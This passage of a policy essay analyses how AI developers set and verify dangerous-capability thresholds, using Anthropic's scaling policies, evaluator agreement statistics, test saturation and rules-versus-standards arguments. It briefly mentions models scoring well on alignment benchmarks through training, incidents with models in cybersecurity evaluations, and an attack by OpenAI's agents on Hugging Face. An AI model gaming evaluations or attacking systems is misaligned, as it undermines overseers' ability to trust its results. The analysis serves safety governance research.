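0.175 + 0.693 × 0.825 = 0.75

One dangerous model in four would go unnoticed even if the wording described the danger perfectly.

High agreement between evaluators doesn't guarantee that a threshold tracks the risk, and a company can make a threshold worse by making it more precise. The ideal correlations in this table are invented.

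| Threshold | Kappa | Ideal correlation with danger | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very vague, but about the right thing | 0.27 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Vague, but about the right thing | 0.48 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Precise test of a weak substitute | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Precise test of a good substitute | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.78 |

A company that replaced the second threshold with the third would nearly double its kappa but catch fewer dangerous models. Replacing the first with the third would be a small improvement. The fourth threshold is the best.

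Nobody can fill in the third column for a real AI threshold, because the catastrophes these thresholds concern haven't happened, so there are no outcomes to compare with the verdicts. Evaluators have to argue for a figure indirectly, from trials, smaller incidents and an understanding of how an attack would work. The formula also fails when evaluators make the same mistake, because that raises kappa without making anyone's verdict more accurate.

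### When a precise test goes wrong

A precise test can measure the wrong thing. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions. Companies use GPQA results to support much broader claims about reasoning.

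Asking the same questions reveals a gap in the cyber rule that counts complete attacks on a simulated network. The claim being tested is that a model could carry out a serious attack on a company. To make results comparable, the test gives every model the same way into the network. Anterola and colleagues call it a proxy, not a direct estimate of success in real cybercrime. A model that was excellent at tricking employees into revealing passwords but poor at everything afterwards would never cross the threshold. Yet Anterola and colleagues estimate that most of the added harm comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware.

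This is a better reason to improve the rule than to go back to "dangerous cyber capability". An evaluator applying that vague phrase would probably consider results from the same simulated network, without stating how much weight they carried. With a written rule, a critic can at least see that phishing is missing. The rule can also combine several tests, which protects it from odd results on any one of them. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, though far more capable than its predecessors overall, did worse than two of them at evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Judged on that test alone, it would have ranked as the safest of the three.

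Companies can also train a model for the test. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. People usually want to raise the score, but a developer facing a capability threshold has more reason to want a low one. Suppose a model can exploit 60 percent of one type of software flaw, and the threshold is 50 percent on a public list of 50 such flaws. If the developer removes everything about those 50 from the training data, the score might fall to 40 percent while the model's ability to exploit other flaws stays the same.

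Evaluators can prevent this by keeping the tasks secret and drawing new ones each time, but they will then agree less often. Suppose a model can solve 55 percent of a large pool of tasks and the pass mark is 50 percent. Two evaluators who use the same 50 tasks get the same result if the model is consistent. If each draws a separate set of 50, they agree only about 68 percent of the time. With 500 tasks each, they agree about 98 percent of the time, so secrecy is practical where tasks are easy to write and grade. Evaluators can't expand a laboratory trial with human participants this way.

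A third problem is that tests stop distinguishing between models. Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, was once a common measure of cyber ability. Mythos Preview solved all of it in April 2026, according to *Overview*, and scored 0.83 on the harder CyberGym. By May the best models could also finish nearly all of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. Evaluators using a pass mark on Cybench would still agree perfectly about today's leading models, since all of them would presumably be above it, but the results couldn't show which models needed stronger safeguards.

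If a model fails a test that is easier than the real task, that is good evidence that the model is not dangerous, but passing is poor evidence that it is dangerous. An easy test therefore works well for ruling out danger until models start passing it. Evaluators then need a harder test, and the saturation of the easy one is a serious loss only if nobody has prepared a replacement.

In April, Anthropic was short of harder tests for Mythos Preview, which had saturated many of the company's "most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". It fell back on the trend in past performance, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on staff opinions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, which it called inherently subjective. Both are worse for agreement than objectively scored tests because an outside evaluator can't easily repeat them.

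Lastly, the number itself may be arbitrary. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety margin in scale between a tested model and the threshold. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence, so nobody could tell whether the company had met the exact number it had set.

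The same policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to survive and spread without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the abilities it had described needed the stricter safeguards.

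A slightly arbitrary threshold does little harm. A driver at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 50, but a speed limit still works better than asking each driver to decide what is too fast. The replication threshold had a more serious fault, because the ability it marked turned out not to need the response attached to it. More exact wording would have helped the company apply that response more consistently, but the response would still have been wrong.

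### The case for keeping judgement open

Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests than most companies. In 2024 it replaced tests named in advance with a positive argument, and in February 2026 it reorganised its whole policy. Anthropic said it had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models clearly approached them, but the company often couldn't tell whether they had passed. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had only a weak case for others to do the same.

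Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

A late trial result is most useful when it shows that last year's model crossed the threshold, because evaluators can then usually assume that a stronger successor has crossed it too. If last year's model did not cross, they learn little about the successor. Slow trials are therefore better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out, but a company that wants to release a model needs to rule it out.

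The current policy asks developers for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone. One advantage of this approach is that an argument can include evidence that nobody thought to test for. For example, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". In its August 2026 risk report, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations. A list of tests written at the start of the year might well have left such incidents out.

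But a second evaluator could have accepted the same incidents and kept "very low" or moved to "moderate". Anthropic's change replaces some disputes about whether a model can "significantly help" a weapon-maker with disputes about whether an argument is strong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy relies on flexibility and strong arguments and that the company can rewrite it at any time, and he concludes that the policy's central principle is trust.

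Anthropic also puts less weight than it used to on the verdict about whether a model has crossed each threshold. It must still address the question, but it may give less detail if the necessary safeguards are already in place. This makes sense for the company because the answer wouldn't change what it does, but it leaves outsiders with less to check and no clear verdict to compare with another company's.

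Judgement also affects when outside review is compulsory. The July 2026 policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its AI research threshold and the published report omits so much that readers couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. If Anthropic interprets an ambiguous threshold narrowly, it can therefore delay compulsory outside review of that interpretation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review when the policy doesn't require one.

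### Publish the evidence before verifying the claims

A different objection is that precise thresholds are premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues this about loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human control altogether. Many people were proposing that outside groups verify companies' safety claims. She thinks this is premature because the claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

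The science is also young, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Even the next few months are hard to forecast, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become far more capable.

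Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first. An investigator would come up with hypotheses about the risk, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigator wasn't lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

She expects three benefits:

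- Competitors could copy a safety practice in enough detail to find out whether it works for them.
- Scientists outside the companies, who don't profit from moving faster, could take part in setting standards.
- Everyone could see which evaluators do careful work and which are too friendly to the companies.

She admits that her organisation, METR, has not fully met this ideal. When it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

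Cotra thinks the world will probably need shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries, so her argument doesn't support leaving the matter to company judgement for good. She disagrees with the advocates of verification mainly about what should come first. She is most convincing about loss of control, where evaluators lack even a good substitute measure. For cyberattacks, evaluators can already count complete attacks on a test network, so there is less reason to wait.

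Waiting also has a downside, since companies will go on making determinations in the meantime. A provisional threshold could help with the research too, because a company can see from it which evidence outsiders need. If companies published that evidence, agreement trials would be much easier to run, because any university group could apply a draft threshold to the same material and compare the verdicts without asking the company for access.

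### A line that binds the developer

The strongest argument for fixing a threshold early is about incentives more than measurement. When a company writes a threshold, the model that might cross it doesn't exist yet, so a strict threshold wouldn't delay a release. Once a finished model is waiting for release, staff have a strong incentive to read a word such as "significantly" leniently.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's earlier policy created pressure in the other direction because the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Releasing a model anyway would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulatory action, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the risk was serious. The February policy dropped that commitment. GovAI doubts that a report admitting unacceptable risk but still defending the release would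 get the same reaction.

GovAI also reports Anthropic's counterargument: crossing a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. This is a serious objection to attaching severe consequences to a threshold, but not to making the threshold precise, and it arguably supports precision. A company can avoid the consequences of "can significantly help" just by interpreting the phrase narrowly. To avoid the consequences of a specified test, it has to test badly, train for the test or change the rule, all of which outsiders are more likely to notice.

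Exact wording still doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it. Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the new version of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset that it moved away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. GovAI agrees that the old commitment was always conditional, and thought it unlikely that Anthropic would have paused. It prefers an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise the company won't keep, but reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments.

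A specific commitment at least makes a retreat visible. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that capabilities don't naturally come in discrete levels. Readers can see exactly what it gave up and judge the reason. If the commitment had been to "prepare appropriate tests in good time", the company could have stopped defining tests that early without changing the wording.

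### Rules, standards and what experts want

Lawyers have long debated the same choice. They call a speed limit a rule, because it settles most cases before they arise, and a duty to drive carefully a standard, because a court decides afterwards what it required. Rules take more work to write well than standards do, but less work to apply. Rules therefore suit frequent, similar situations, and standards suit rare and varied ones.

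This comparison has mixed implications for AI. Leading developers release a modest number of important models each year, and each differs from the last, which favours a standard. But a standard works in law largely because an independent court applies it, hears both sides and publishes its reasons. A developer that applies a standard to its own model has the standard's flexibility without a court's independent oversight. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it wants third parties to judge such arguments eventually.

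Standards can also become more like rules over time, as courts decide cases and later courts follow those decisions. AI evaluators could do something similar by publishing their decisions and the reasons for them. After ten published decisions about what counts as "significant help", an evaluator of the eleventh model would have much less freedom to interpret the phrase. This would work only if the decisions included enough evidence for others to compare cases, which is another reason to publish that evidence.

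Experts seem to want thresholds that are both verifiable and durable. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also wanted thresholds to be justified, to account for uncertainty and to stay useful as AI changes. Outsiders could have verified a threshold tied to Cybench, but it would have stopped being useful within two years.

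A threshold can be verifiable without being quantitative. The survey's chart of eight possible qualities appears to be ordered by support, with "verifiable" the most supported and "quantitative" the least. Participants also thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They disagreed about how to justify particular thresholds and how many levels there should be, and some questioned whether thresholds are a suitable tool.

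These answers are only moderately strong evidence. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and many came from a network that advises the OECD on AI policy. Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey never directly asked whether thresholds are appropriate, so it may have implied that they are. The survey also took place before the 2026 models saturated many tests, and participants might now give more weight to whether a threshold is future-proof.

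### A stable danger with replaceable tests

One compromise is to keep the danger fixed and let the tests change. Koessler and colleagues come close to this when they recommend using a risk threshold to set capability thresholds. A full version would have four parts, illustrated here with a hypothetical cyber threshold.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Statement of the danger | A model can take over a typical company's network without expert help |
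| Test annex | The current simulated network, harness, budget, number of runs and pass mark |
| Early-warning level | The model completes at least half of the 32 steps on average |
| Review date | Every six months, or sooner if a leading model scores above 90 percent |

The statement lets evaluators recognise when the tests no longer measure the danger. It should include a baseline and its date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns that judging each model against what is already available can lead to "risk creep". Suppose a threshold allows an uplift of up to 5 percentage points, and each of ten successive models adds 3 points to the best one before it. No model crosses the threshold when compared with the previous best, but together they add 30 points. If the baseline were fixed before the first model, the second would cross the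 threshold. The Forum also notes that a fixed baseline may hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

A fixed baseline helps evaluators agree at first, because they all compare the model with the same thing, but it becomes harder to use over time. Evaluators may no longer be able to run the old tools or find participants who haven't learned from newer AI, and would then have to estimate what the baseline group would have achieved.

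The statement has a larger cost if evaluators can use it to overrule the tests. It seems reasonable to let them answer "crossed" when a model passes no test but is obviously dangerous. Suppose that the tests put 7 of 40 models above the line, and that each of two evaluators independently overrules the result for 10 percent of the other 33. They would disagree on

33 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6 models

which is as many as in the 40-case example where kappa was only 0.48. If each overruled only 2 percent of the results, they would disagree on about one. Evaluators should therefore overrule a test rarely, in writing, and only towards "crossed", so that a company can't use the statement to escape a bad result.

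The replaceable annex deals with saturation and training for the test, but makes verdicts from different years hard to compare, because the same model might be judged "not crossed" under one version and "crossed" under the next. Whoever revises the annex should run several older models through both versions and publish every verdict that changes. The developer shouldn't control the revision alone, and a new version shouldn't apply to a model already under test unless it is stricter. Anthropic found it impractical for its board to approve tests that changed so often, so a technical body that can act quickly would be a better choice for approving revisions.

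Early-warning levels give a company time to prepare, and results on the simulated network give some idea of how much. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the first full attacks in April. A warning level set at half the steps would have given about two months' notice. That is a short time for a company that needs to improve its security, and someone choosing the level beforehand might have picked a less useful one.

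The same result also shows a drawback of adding a warning level. Opus 4.6 was almost exactly at that level, so two evaluators who repeated the test could easily have disagreed about whether the model reached it, although neither would have seen a complete attack. Every extra level creates more close cases. Disagreement at a warning level matters little, however, if the only consequence is more testing, as with Anthropic's replication checkpoint. Anthropic's current policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured levels might be sensible for AI research as well, with less demanding safeguards.

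Fixed review dates stop a company from keeping a useless test because it likes the results, but they can also lead to rushed work. Anthropic gave up its three-month interval because it forced teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness and better methods. Two hurried evaluators may both give a model too little help to show what it can do, and so agree that it has not crossed the threshold. If intervals are long, new models can come out between reviews. Anthropic released two versions of its leading models within about two months in autumn 2026. A sensible schedule would set the latest date for a review and let a saturated test or a serious incident bring it forward.
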